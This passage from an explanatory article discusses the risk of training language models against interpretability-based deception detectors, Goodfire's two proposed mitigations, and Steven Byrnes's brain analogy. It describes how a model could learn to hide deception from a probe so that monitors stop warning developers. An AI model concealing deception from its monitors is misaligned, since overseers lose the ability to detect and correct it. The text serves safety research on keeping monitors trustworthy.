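Researchers use interpretability tools to check whether a model is doing something harmful that its answers don't reveal. Some critics therefore object to using the same tools in training, and call it "the most forbidden technique". Suppose a detector finds signs of deception in the activations, and training penalises the model whenever the detector responds. The model can lower the penalty by becoming honest, or by representing deception in a form that the detector misses. If the second change is easier, training will favour it, and the detector will no longer warn developers about the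 deception that remains. This corresponds to the row of the pirate table in which the trainer deletes the gradient for p and q grows.

Goodfire accepts that simple versions of such training have this flaw, and gives two main answers. The first, from its work on hallucinations, is to run the probe used for the reward on a frozen copy of the model. If the probe read the activations of the model in training, the model could raise its reward by changing those activations while writing the same false statement. With a frozen copy, changes inside the trained model affect the reward only if they also change the text. Goodfire reports that, to its surprise, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

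That closes one route, but the model could still learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy doesn't recognise as false. This might become easier as the trained model grows more capable relative to the copy. The method also depends on the unwanted behaviour showing in the text, as a false statement does but a hidden motive may not.

The second answer is to use different tools for training and testing. Training would use tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while a thorough examination before release would use slower, more flexible ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model. Goodfire acknowledges that this is hypothetical and would need extensive testing. The most successful tools so far share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so training that gets around one might get around others.

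It isn't clear how far the objection applies to selecting parts of a gradient. Selection doesn't reward the model for avoiding a detector, and preventative steering removes the pressure to learn the trait. However, if a discarded feature would have lowered the loss, the remaining error still pushes the model toward any substitute that the labels miss. The risk therefore depends on whether the method removes the error or only blocks one way of correcting it.

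Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, conditionally defends connecting interpretability to rewards. He argues that the human brain does something similar. People feel distress when they believe a friend is suffering, even far away, so the brain's reward system must respond to specific activity in a person's learned model of the world. Yet a lifetime of learning generally doesn't teach people to get around their compassion. He concludes that some designs could be very helpful for safety and that others would make the problem worse. He thinks we lack a theory that tells them apart, and he expects it to look quite different from Goodfire's current work.
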